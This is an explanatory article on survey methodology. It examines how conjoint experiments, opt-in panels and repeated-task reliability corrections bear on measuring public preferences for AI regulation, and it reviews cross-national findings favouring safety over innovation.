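# Can short online surveys reliably measure public preferences over AI governance trade-offs?

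## What does a short online trade-off task measure?

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many disputes about it involve trade-offs, such as how much innovation to give up for safety, whether governments or AI companies should write the rules, and whether countries should act alone or by agreement. Governments, researchers and campaign groups want to know how the public would settle these disputes. A cheap way to ask is a short online survey that shows each respondent a few pairs of invented policy proposals and asks them to pick one from each pair. Analysts can then use thousands of these choices to estimate how much each feature of a proposal affected people's decisions.

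The method is called conjoint analysis, a name that comes from the mathematical psychology of the 1960s. Market researchers made it popular because customers could judge a car or a hotel from a description before anyone had built it. Political scientists adopted it widely only when surveys moved onto computers, which can generate a new random proposal for every screen (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, 2019).

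### Why an ordinary poll question is not enough

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked the same 14,239 people in seven countries both kinds of question. Early in the survey, respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answer was 5.28. They didn't have to give anything up to agree. Someone who would accept any rule that never delayed a product and someone who would shut the industry down could both answer 6, so a minister would learn from the result that people want rules, but very little about which ones.

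Asking about safety and innovation in separate questions doesn't help much, since many people will say yes to both. Pollsters are trained to ask this way. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that textbooks warn question writers never to join two matters in one item. Following that rule keeps each question clear but leaves out the trade-off. Real laws combine several provisions, and a voter or legislator who likes only half of them still has to accept or reject the whole law.

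### A conjoint task, worked through

Suppose that every proposal for regulating AI has the three features that Lundgren and Tallberg used. It aims for either safety or innovation, is written by either government or technology companies, and applies either nationally or internationally. Survey researchers call the features "attributes", their possible values "levels", and a complete proposal a "profile". Three attributes with two levels each make eight possible profiles, and the computer picks the levels at random.

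The first respondent in this invented survey chooses between two proposals. Proposal A would protect people's safety through rules that the government writes for one country. Proposal B would promote innovation through rules that technology companies write for all countries. A person who wants both safety and international rules must decide which matters more. She picks B, but researchers can't tell from this one choice which of the three differences decided it. Over many choices, the random draw pairs safety with government as often as with companies, and with national rules as often as with international ones. If safety proposals win more often than innovation proposals, the other two attributes cannot be the reason.

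Here are eight such choices, each from a different respondent.

| Choice | Proposal A | Proposal B | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safety, government, national | innovation, companies, international | B |
| 2 | innovation, government, international | safety, companies, national | B |
| 3 | safety, companies, international | innovation, government, national | A |
| 4 | safety, government, international | safety, companies, national | B |
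| 5 | innovation, companies, national | innovation, government, international | B |
| 6 | innovation, companies, international | safety, government, national | B |
| 7 | safety, government, international | innovation, companies, national | A |
| 8 | innovation, government, national | safety, companies, international | A |

Eight of the table's sixteen profiles aim at safety, and respondents picked five of those eight. The *marginal mean* of a level is the share of profiles with that level that people chose, whatever else those profiles contained. It is 5/8, or 62.5%, for safety and 3/8, or 37.5%, for innovation. In a forced choice between two options, a marginal mean of 50% means that a level neither raises nor lowers a profile's chance of being chosen. Both levels of the other two attributes have a marginal mean of 4/8, or 50%.

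The *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, is the change in a profile's chance of being picked when one attribute moves from one level to another. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced it. Going from innovation to safety, the AMCE in the table is 62.5 − 37.5 = 25 percentage points. In symbols,

$$\text{AMCE} = E\left[\bar{Y}(\text{safety}, a) - \bar{Y}(\text{innovation}, a)\right]$$

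where $a$ stands for the levels of the remaining attributes, $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the population that would pick such a profile over a randomly drawn rival, and $E$ averages over all the values that $a$ can take. The simple subtraction gives the right answer if the computer draws each attribute independently and if, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) restates the conditions, neither the earlier tasks nor the order of the two profiles affects the choice.

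Choices 4 and 5 pull the results towards 50%. Both proposals in each choice share an aim, so one safety profile had to win and the other had to lose, whatever the respondent thought of safety. In the six pairs that compared safety with innovation, safety won four (67%). Lundgren and Tallberg's software ruled out identical proposals, but any given attribute still matched in about 43% of their pairs, so a marginal mean from their data understates the gap between the two aims in a direct comparison. Clayton and colleagues recommend analysing the pair instead of the profile, partly because that directly answers questions such as how often safety beats innovation.

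An AMCE combines how many people lean each way with how strongly they lean, so Bansak and colleagues warn that a positive one does not mean that most people prefer the level in question. For example, in a group of ten, four people might always choose the safety proposal, while the other six care mainly about who writes the rules and choose innovation only when both proposals have the same rule-writer. When a safety proposal is paired with an innovation proposal, these six still pick safety a quarter of the time, because the rule-writers differ in half the pairs, and in half of those the one they prefer is in the safety proposal. Safety therefore wins 55% of the contests, although six of the ten people would choose innovation if all else were equal.

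The estimated effect also depends on the mix of proposals in the survey. If people value safety more when government is in charge, a survey in which government writes the rules in most proposals would yield a larger effect of safety than one with an even split. Comparisons between groups can also mislead when an attribute has three or more levels. An AMCE always compares a level with a baseline, so two groups that disagree only about the baseline will seem to disagree about the other levels too. In *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) found this problem in published articles. Comparing marginal means avoids it, and Lundgren and Tallberg report their main results that way.

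### Rating scales and best-worst scaling

Researchers can also ask respondents to rate each proposal, usually from 1 to 7, either instead of a forced choice or alongside it. Ratings let respondents show that they dislike both proposals, which a forced choice does not. But people use the scale differently. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did, which the researchers attributed more to answering habits than to real enthusiasm. Ratings also let people call everything important. In the same survey, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint.

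Best-worst scaling is suited to long lists. A respondent sees a few items at a time, say job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and picks the most and least important. Further screens show other combinations. An item's score is the number of times the respondent picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important. *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013) applies the method to six holiday destinations, shown in ten sets of three. Each destination appeared five times, so scores could range from −5 to +5. The method needs fewer questions than comparing every pair, and the difference grows quickly with the length of the list, since six items make 15 pairs but 72 items make 2,556. The scores show only the relative priority of the items, so someone who worries about everything on the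 list can get the same scores as someone who worries about nothing on it.

### Where the respondents come from

Lundgren and Tallberg got their respondents from Dynata, which runs opt-in panels, or pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, describes how panel companies recruit members. They buy banner and search advertisements, pay news and shopping sites to offer visitors a tick-box to join, post offers on sites where shoppers collect points, and reward members who bring in friends. Very few people who see these offers join. A team of academics who built their own panel showed a banner more than 17 million times and gained 3,431 members from it.

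New members typically confirm by email and fill in a profile with details such as their age, education and work. The company later uses these profiles to decide whom to invite to each survey. It pays members in cash, points or entries in a prize draw, generally only if they finish. In one early study of panel members' motives, 59% mentioned the rewards, 42% curiosity and 28% the wish to have their views heard.

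Panels lean heavily towards some groups, so vendors do not draw a sample of, say, 2,000 British adults at random. They usually set quotas for how many respondents of each age, gender and level of education the sample should contain. If one panel cannot fill the quotas, the vendor buys respondents from other sources. Pew Research Center (2023) tested one opt-in sample in which about three-fifths of the respondents came from a single panel and the rest from three aggregators, firms that gather respondents from several sources.

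Weighting corrects imbalances that remain after quotas. In the common procedure, called raking or rim weighting, a program adjusts respondents' weights until the age groups match the census, then does the same for gender and education. Each adjustment can slightly disturb the earlier ones, so the program repeats the cycle until all of them match. The corrections can be large. Only 3% of Lundgren and Tallberg's British respondents fell into the lowest education group, and the British weights ranged from 0.34 to 16.37, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 48 times as much as the least. Their main results held up without weights. Pew Research Center notes that some vendors don't weight by default because they believe good quotas make it unnecessary.

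Quotas and weights cannot balance a characteristic that nobody measured. A person who answers surveys for points may well be more at ease with technology than a neighbour of the same age, gender and schooling, and that difference could skew the results of a survey about AI. The alternative is a probability-based panel, whose organisers draw people at random from a database that includes most of the population and invite only those people. Baker and colleagues advised researchers to avoid opt-in panels whenever they need accurate estimates of population values. Their evidence is old. As much as a third of American adults did not use the internet regularly at the time, and AAPOR's *Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* (2023) calls the earlier reports on the subject "aging". But the pollster Gary Langer was still quoting the 2010 warning against claims of "representativeness" at AAPOR's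 conference in May 2026, and he added newer comparisons that also favour random samples (Langer, 2026). The objection that online panels miss people who are offline has lost much of its force since 2010, but the objection that opt-in panels rely on volunteers has not.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether such a survey is reliable may want to know whether the same person would give the same answer if faced with the same choice again, whether a new sample would produce the same average, or whether the answers match what people would want if they thought the matter through. Survey researchers call the last of these validity and distinguish it from reliability.

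In conjoint tasks, individual choices are much less stable than average effects across a sample. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published political science conjoint studies with new respondents. When they repeated a respondent's first task a few moments later, on average only 77% picked the same profile, while random choice would give 50%. Yet the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) from the new samples followed the published ones closely, with a median correlation of 0.9 within a study.

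A single answer can be a poor guide to what one respondent thinks even when the survey average is stable. Suppose 1,000 people choose between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal, and 700 of them truly prefer safety. Each person has a 15% chance of recording the opposite of what they prefer because they hurried or misread a row, which is called a swapping error. About 595 of the 700 pick safety, and about 45 of the other 300 pick it by mistake, so the total for safety is about 640, or 64%. If the same people answer again, with new errors independent of the first, the total will again be near 640, give or take ten or so. About 255 people will have changed their answer, but roughly half will have switched in each direction, so their changes nearly cancel.

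However, the survey consistently underestimates the true figure of 70%. Repeating it or using a larger sample will still give about 64%, because the larger group loses 105 people to slips and gains only 45. Clayton and colleagues' paper offers a correction based on how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again, which would bring the figure in this example back to 70%.

For errors to cancel out in the average, they must also be unrelated to the proposals' content. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents picked the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time, but this favoured neither safety nor innovation because each appeared first equally often. If careless readers were instead drawn to the word "safety" wherever it appeared, their errors would bias the average in every new sample, and replications would agree closely despite the bias.

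A more valid question can even be less reliable. Clayton and colleagues gave people a conjoint about political candidates and ordinary questions on the same topics, then repeated both about a week later. Respondents gave the same answer to 79.5% of the conjoint choices and to between 86.7% and 97.4% of the ordinary questions. Clayton and colleagues expect the conjoint to be more valid because it resembles a real decision, but repeating the questions tested only reliability. Judged by reliability alone, "AI requires regulation" would probably be an excellent item, but the minister still couldn't learn from it what people would trade for what.

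Testing validity requires comparing survey results with something outside the survey. Bansak and colleagues cite two such comparisons. In one, a conjoint experiment came close to the results of actual Swiss votes on citizenship applications. In the other, the qualities that residents of Indian slums said they valued in a local political broker matched those of their actual brokers. Both concern judgements about people, of the kind that respondents or their neighbours had made in real life. Few people have had to choose between a safety-first and an innovation-first law on AI, so there is no similar record of behaviour to compare with the survey. Even a match with past votes would show only that the task predicts what people do, which can differ from what they would want after hearing the arguments.

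## What have such tasks found about AI governance?

In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person made nine choices like those in the worked example, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, people read a short introduction that gave the benefits and risks at similar length. The warfare introduction mentioned battlefield advantages on one side, and arms races and human responsibility on the other. The researchers had registered in advance their predictions that people would favour safety over innovation, government over technology firms, and international over national rules.

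All three predictions held in the pooled data, but the second and third differences were small. People chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, while the other two gaps were 2.9 points each.

### How large is a 12-point gap?

Twelve points may sound like very little for a headline finding. Part of the reason is that so many pairs shared an aim. Each proposal had seven possible rivals, three of them with the same aim, so 3/7 of the pairs (43%) carried no information about safety. Let $p$ be the share of the remaining pairs in which the safety proposal won. Then

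$$\text{gap} = \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{4}{7}\,p\right) - \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{4}{7}(1-p)\right) = \tfrac{4}{7}(2p-1)$$

A gap of 0.125 gives $p \approx 0.61$, so respondents chose safety in about 61% of its direct comparisons with innovation. Even if every respondent had picked safety every time, the gap would have been only 0.57. By the same formula, respondents chose government rules and international rules in between 52% and 53% of their direct comparisons, which is close to an even split.

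Slips reduce these numbers further. With the 15% error rate from the earlier example, a true share of 66% would appear as 61%. Lundgren and Tallberg's design didn't include a repeated task, so their data can't be used to estimate the actual error rate.

### Seven countries, several patterns

The results also vary a lot between countries, which the pooled figures don't show. The table's first three columns of numbers give gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means people leaned the other way. An asterisk marks a gap too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The last column gives the result of the formula above for each country.

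| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Direct contests won by safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 68% |
| US | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 58% |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 | 53% |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |
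| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 61% |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety. All seven estimates are in that direction, but those for China and India fall just short of statistical significance (both are significant without survey weights). The Chinese estimate is precise, with a 95% interval from about zero to under 3 points, so a strong preference for safety among these respondents is very unlikely. The Indian interval reaches about 6 points, so a modest preference is possible there.

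Chinese respondents preferred government to companies as the writer of the rules by 10.5 points, the largest such gap in the survey, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards companies. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

Because the samples are about equal in size, the pooled result gives South Africa as much weight as India. China and India have roughly four-fifths of the seven countries' combined population, and weighting each country by population would cut the safety gap from 12.5 points to about 5. The pooled figure is correct as an average over countries, but "the public in seven countries prefers safety by 12 points" is a poor summary of it.

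The preference for safety was similar across uses of AI, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. The other two preferences varied more. Government had an advantage over companies of 3 to 5 points in policing and warfare but no detectable advantage in the workplace. Its advantage was also weaker in whichever domain came first. The preference for international rules was 5.0 points for warfare and about 2 for the other domains. These differences make sense, since weapons cross borders and employers already run workplaces, and people clicking at random would not have produced them.

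### Who leaned which way

Before the choice tasks, respondents rated AI on a scale from opportunity to risk. Those who rated it closer to risk chose safety more often, as did those who thought its consequences unpredictable and those who expected it to affect them badly. People who wanted their country to cooperate with others, even if that meant giving up some sovereignty, favoured international rules, while people who rejected such cooperation had almost no preference either way.

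These links are modest evidence that the choices reflect something about the people who made them. The evidence would be stronger if more time had passed between the questions, because someone who calls AI a risk may pick the safety proposal a few minutes later partly to stay consistent.

Left-right ideology predicted little about respondents' preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to want government in charge, but found only limited support for this. The roughly 23% of respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly leaned further towards government than the rest, but no further towards safety.

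The biggest reported difference was between 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, and 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's safety gap was 8.5 points smaller, and its preference for government over companies was 8.6 points larger. Most people who write AI policy would probably fall into the elite group. If the difference is real, they may underestimate how much other people care about safety and overestimate how much those people want government to handle it. But the researchers had not planned to test this difference, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

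### Is policy out of step with the public?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They estimated how often people would choose each of the eight possible proposals. International rules written by governments for safety ranked highest, at about 59%, and national rules written by companies to promote innovation ranked lowest, at about 41%. They match the top proposal to the EU's AI Act and the bottom one to the current US approach, which they judge the least consistent with public preferences, even among Americans.

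The claim is well supported on the aim of regulation but much weaker on who writes the rules and whether they are national or international. According to the US estimates, Americans would choose a company-written national proposal aimed at safety about 57% of the time, and a government-written international one aimed at innovation about 43% of the time. On this measure, the US could keep both self-regulation and purely national rules and lose almost no support, as long as the rules aimed at safety, so nearly all of the American mismatch comes from the aim. Companies might not write such rules, however, and respondents may have doubted that they would.

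Given the ratings, "misaligned" also sounds too strong. On the 1-to-7 scale, the researchers' predicted ratings range from about 4.5 for the least popular combination to about 4.8 for the most popular, so the average person mildly supports everything on offer. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that innovation-first policies may meet more public resistance. They could be right, but a preference of a third of a point is weak evidence. Respondents also never saw the AI Act or an American executive order. The researchers decided which invented proposal each real policy resembles, and real policies rarely have a single aim.

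The researchers name three limits. The design reduces regulation to three features with two options each, seven countries can't represent every context, and the survey measured opinion only once. The third is probably the most serious, because the fieldwork is now a year old and the results link the preference for safety to how risky people think AI is. The researchers compare AI to nuclear energy, where support for regulation has changed with perceived risks and with events.

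### An older experiment on banning algorithms

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, Ehret ran a conjoint experiment in Germany, the UK, Chile, India and China (*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, 2022). Each respondent saw five pairs of algorithms and said which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms varied on seven attributes, including the risk to the respondent's own job, the creation of new jobs, the handling of private data, and discrimination. The sample had only 932 respondents, an average of fewer than 200 per country, all from opt-in panels.

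Both economic and ethical concerns affected support for banning an algorithm. A high risk of unemployment raised the chance of a ban by 15 percentage points in Germany, 11 in the UK and Chile, and 7 in China and India, compared with an algorithm that threatened no jobs. Creating jobs lowered the chance of a ban by 13 or 14 points in Germany, the UK and China, and by somewhat less elsewhere. Taking data without consent raised the chance by 22 points in Germany, 14 in the UK, and 8 or 9 in India and China, but not at all in Chile. Ehret found clear effects of discrimination in Germany, the UK and Chile, but none distinguishable from chance in China or India.

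Ehret then estimated how likely people would be to ban an algorithm that created jobs and threatened none, but also discriminated, took data without consent and made decisions that nobody could understand. The likelihood was no lower than average in any of the five countries, and it was higher in Germany. This trade-off between economic gains and harm is similar, though not identical, to the choice between safety and innovation.

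Four countries appear in both studies. In each study, Germans and Britons reacted strongly to harms, while Indians and Chinese people reacted weakly. The two experiments were six years apart and used different panels, attributes and questions, so the match is some evidence that the difference between these countries is real.

Careless answers shrink every effect towards zero, so they could make respondents seem indifferent to harm. This doesn't explain the Chinese results, because Chinese respondents in Ehret's study reacted to new jobs as strongly as Germans did, and in the later survey they had the strongest views of any country's respondents about who should write the rules. Carelessness is harder to dismiss for India, where most effects were small in both studies. Ehret's Indian sample was also young, educated and 70% male.

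It is much less certain why the countries differ. Ehret suggests that people in richer societies give more weight to ethical concerns, and Lundgren and Tallberg similarly point to economic development and the appeal of growth. But wealth can't be the only reason. Lundgren and Tallberg class both South Africa and China as upper-middle-income countries, yet the safety gap was 14.2 points in South Africa and 1.3 points in China.

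### Where other surveys agree

Pollsters have put the trade-off between safety and speed more bluntly, mostly to Americans:

- Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible at the expense of those rules.
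- Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters that split 8 in 10 for careful development and 2 in 10 for rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found a majority of 2,702 registered voters for stricter regulation even when the question warned that America might lose its lead.
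- The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. They chose the standards by 78% to 8%.

Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* found that 89% of 1,928 UK adults agreed with a statement that put safety before speed. However, agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing between two.

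The sponsors don't all want the same answer. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, while Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to promote American competitiveness in technology. Their polls used different wordings and samples but found the same direction, which is fairly good evidence that the direction of the American average is reliable. The polls were also taken at different times, Swartz's in April 2026 and the AI Policy Institute's in June, which slightly reduces the concern about relying on a single point in time.

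The two surveys differ on how strongly the public prefers safety, and neither gives a definitive level of support. Safety won about 65% of direct contests in Lundgren and Tallberg's US sample, while roughly 90% of those who gave Gallup an opinion chose it. Gallup's alternative to safety was faster development with fewer rules. The conjoint respondents had to reject a regulation that would strengthen innovation, which sounds much more attractive, and they also had two other features to weigh.

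The agreement could still come from a shared bias, such as people endorsing anything labelled "safety" until someone mentions the drawbacks. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* found in six countries that mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support for it more than any other argument tested. Fathom's *AI Governance* is another recent attempt to find out what Americans would give up.

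### Where the picture is less clear

Public preferences about who should write the rules depend heavily on the options offered. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In Lundgren and Tallberg's US sample, respondents chose government in only about 52% of direct comparisons, and Balara describes voters as divided over who should regulate.

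In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked an arrangement or said that no oversight was necessary, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. These answers suggest that a forced choice between government and companies would push the result towards 50%, because it offers neither "none of the above" nor a partnership. People with no view have to pick one, and so do people who want both involved.

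Brazilians in the conjoint slightly favoured rules written by companies, which seems to conflict with a survey by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) surveyed 6,961 people in six countries, including Brazil and South Africa. Respondents wanted government to decide when AI is safe and didn't want companies to develop it without restrictions. Both findings could be true, since someone can want companies to draft rules and the state to have the final word. But AlgoSoc used separate agree-or-disagree statements, so its respondents never had to choose between companies and government.

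The evidence on international rules is somewhat more coherent. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv's *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* reports early results from a mid-2024 conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China. Respondents compared international agreements that differed in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, how the agreement would be enforced, and which problem it covered. They favoured broad participation, leadership by the United Nations and some form of enforcement. Every option was international, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose an international agreement over national rules.

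That matters most for the US and China, the two countries where Lundgren and Tallberg found no preference for international rules. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2025) ran parallel surveys in both countries and found that people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. Someone who likes a UN-led treaty in the abstract might therefore hesitate over rules agreed with the rival country. Sargent and colleagues' results complicate this for Americans, many of whom chose multinational partnerships, although 72% also rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

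Some studies that look relevant don't measure a trade-off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked roughly 1,800 people each in Germany and the US how important four features were when they chose an AI service. Safety, meaning measures against illegal or harmful content, averaged 5.65 out of 7 among Americans and 5.29 among Germans. The conjoint showed the reverse order, with a larger safety gap in Germany. These results don't really conflict, because Americans rated all four features higher, so their higher score for safety need not mean that they would give up more for it. Safety ranked first among the four features in Germany and second in the US, behind accuracy. These rankings fit the conjoint better than the average ratings do.

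People's priorities can differ between two question formats, even within one survey. When Gallego and colleagues asked people to rank their concerns about AI, autonomous weapons and job losses came first. In the conjoint, the same respondents gave more support to agreements about personal data. The researchers wonder whether people think governance works better for privacy than for weapons, but they don't yet know.

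## How often do people change their answer within minutes, and why?

Clayton and colleagues made a small change to the ordinary conjoint survey and found that only 77% of people repeated their own choice. Respondents made five choices on a subject and then faced the first choice again, with only the left-right order of the two profiles switched. The share who pick the same profile both times is the survey's *intra-respondent reliability*, or IRR.

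The eight replicated studies covered subjects including climate agreements, housing developments, immigration and political candidates, and 3,289 Americans each completed two of them. The IRR ranged from 73.0% to 80.7%, even though the researchers had removed people who failed an attention check.

The published effects and the new ones (170 AMCEs in all) have a median correlation of 0.9, but this doesn't show that the effects are the right size. Respondents in the original studies presumably answered by mistake about as often as those in the new ones. If so, both sets of estimates are too small by a similar proportion, which leaves them highly correlated.

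Older research on unstable answers mostly compared interviews held weeks, months or years apart. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) describes two problems with such long gaps. People may learn something in between that gives them a good reason to change their answer, and those who return for a second interview may be steadier than those who don't. A gap of a few minutes removes both problems but creates another, since respondents might remember their first answer and repeat it. This doesn't seem to happen much in conjoint surveys, where the tasks all look alike. None of the 9,472 people in Clayton and colleagues' thirteen surveys mentioned seeing the same task twice, even when asked to explain their choices in detail. Some may have noticed without mentioning it, and if they repeated their first answer to seem consistent, the true share of matching answers is a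 little below 77%.

Swapping the columns guards against a different mistake, which is counting a habit of clicking on one side as a reliable answer. Someone who always clicks on the left would look perfectly reliable if the columns stayed in place and perfectly unreliable if they were swapped. Clayton and colleagues ran three more surveys to see how much this mattered. In two of them, agreement was slightly lower without the swap, whereas habitual left-clicking would have made it higher.

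Jenke and King used variants of the same design in 53 of their 59 surveys, and on average 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. They also calculated that between 11% and 33% of a 1948 panel of voters in Elmira, New York, gave a different vote choice a month later, a wide range because some people dropped out. King is also an author of the paper by Clayton and colleagues, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other, but Clayton and colleagues also cite similar results from choice experiments in other fields.

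### From changed answers to an error rate

Clayton and colleagues assume that everyone has a preference and makes a swapping error with probability τ. Two answers to the same task agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{IRR} = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$$

With τ at 15%, about 72% of people answer correctly twice and about 2% answer wrongly twice, so roughly 75% look consistent. Solving the equation for τ gives

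$$\tau = \frac{1-\sqrt{2\,\text{IRR}-1}}{2}$$

The equation has a second solution above one half, but that would mean people usually pick the proposal they like less.

Now let $\rho$ be the share of people who truly prefer a profile with a given level, such as safety. The share who pick it is

$$\rho(1-\tau) + (1-\rho)\tau = \tau + (1-2\tau)\rho$$

An AMCE is the difference between two such shares, one for safety and one for innovation. The τ standing alone appears in both and cancels, which leaves

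$$\text{observed AMCE} = (1-2\tau)\times\text{true AMCE} = \sqrt{2\,\text{IRR}-1}\,\times\,\text{true AMCE}$$

So errors shrink every effect by the same factor, and dividing by that factor undoes the damage.

Lundgren and Tallberg planned no repeated task, so anyone who wants to correct their safety gap has to borrow an IRR from elsewhere. Clayton and colleagues recommend trying a range of values when that happens. The table does this for the headline gap of 12 points. (Starting from the unrounded 12.5 adds less than a point to each result.)

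| Assumed IRR | Error rate τ | Part of the true gap that survives | True gap behind an observed 12 points | Sample needed, compared with error-free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18% | 0.63 | about 19 | 2.5 times |
| 75% | 15% | 0.71 | about 17 | 2 times |
| 80% | 11% | 0.77 | about 15.5 | 1.7 times |

The preference for safety is therefore probably stronger than it looks, by roughly a third to a half. The other two gaps grow in the same proportion, but only from 2.9 points to about 4 at an IRR of 75%. None of the eight replicated studies was about AI and all the new samples were American, so the borrowed values could be inaccurate for Brazil or China.

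The last column of the table follows from the same formula. Slips shrink the effect, but the random noise in a yes-or-no choice stays about as large. To detect an effect 0.71 times the size with the same certainty, a researcher needs $1/0.71^2$ times as many choices. The general formula is $1/(2\,\text{IRR}-1)$, which gives exactly twice as many choices at an IRR of 75%.

Correcting the estimate afterwards doesn't recover the lost precision. The correction divides the effect and its margin of error by the same number, so if chance could explain the result before, it still can. The margin then grows slightly more, because τ is itself an estimate. Lundgren and Tallberg have nine choices from each of 14,239 people, so their pooled results are still precise enough despite the loss. Ehret's 2019 experiment on banning algorithms had only about 930 choices per country, which at an IRR of 75% provide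 about as much information as 465 choices made without error.

The correction assumes that the errors in a person's two answers are independent of each other and unrelated to what the person prefers. If someone misunderstands "technology firms" the same way both times, repeating the question won't reveal the error, and the corrected effect will still be wrong. To check whether some choices produce more errors than others, Clayton and colleagues measured the IRR of 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples and looked for pairs that were unreliable in both. The two sets of IRRs correlated at only 0.23, which chance could explain. They also tried profiles that were inconsistent, wordy or nearly identical, but only extreme and artificial examples changed the IRR noticeably. The search was thorough, but it covered politics and news, where people know what the words mean. A proposal for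 "international" rules written by "technology firms" might puzzle respondents more than one for national rules written by government.

### Repeats that arose by chance

Lundgren and Tallberg may be able to calculate their survey's actual IRR without asking anyone anything new. Their eight possible proposals make only 28 different pairs. If the survey software drew each task independently, any two tasks had a 1 in 28 chance of presenting the same pair. The three tasks in each domain can be matched with one another in three ways, so over the three domains each person had nine chances of a repeat:

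$$14{,}239 \times 9 \times \tfrac{1}{28} \approx 4{,}600$$

Repeats across domains don't count, because someone can sensibly want international rules for weapons and national ones for offices. The 4,600 repeats would still be enough to estimate the IRR to within about 1.3 points, and the roughly 650 in each country would be enough to estimate that country's IRR to within about 3 points.

These accidental repeats would measure consistency less well than planned ones, because at most one other task would separate them and people would be more likely to remember their answer. About half would show the proposals in the same order and half would swap them. Comparing agreement in the two halves would show how much of the inconsistency comes from a tendency to pick the first-listed proposal. Respondents picked it 55.8% of the time, which is what would happen if about 12% of choices went to the first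 proposal whatever it contained. If the software deliberately avoided showing a pair twice, there are no repeats to analyse.

Clayton and colleagues also estimate the IRR for surveys without any repeats. They take all the pairs of tasks that each respondent completed and calculate how often the two answers agree when the tasks differ in, say, seven attributes, then six, then five. They then extend the trend to zero differences. In all eight of their studies, the resulting estimate came close to the figure from the planned repeat.

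### When one group slips more than another

Comparisons between groups need more care because error can differ from group to group. Clayton and colleagues often found lower reliability among younger, non-white and male respondents. Jenke and King found that instability was 11 percentage points, or 40%, lower in their oldest age group (over 60) than in their youngest (18 to 25). These figures imply that about 27.5% of the youngest group and 16.5% of the oldest changed their answer.

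Suppose both age groups have a true safety gap of 20 points. With those error rates, the survey would show about 13 points for the young and 16 for the old, and a newspaper could report that older people care more about AI safety. If the true gap were 22 points for the young and 20 for the old, the survey would still show a larger gap for the old, about 16 points to 15. Correcting each group's result with its own IRR would put the young ahead.

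Clayton and colleagues calculated 1,870 such differences between groups in the AMCEs from their eight replications. The correction made 82% of them larger, as usually happens when both groups' effects have shrunk. It made about 12% smaller, because the group with the stronger apparent preference had also answered more carefully, and about 5% changed sign. For example, in new data for Hainmueller and Hopkins's study of immigration, men and women seemed to differ by 4 points over immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorisation. After correction, the difference was half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. In Arias and Blair's study of climate migration, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners, but after correction Democrats seemed more opposed.

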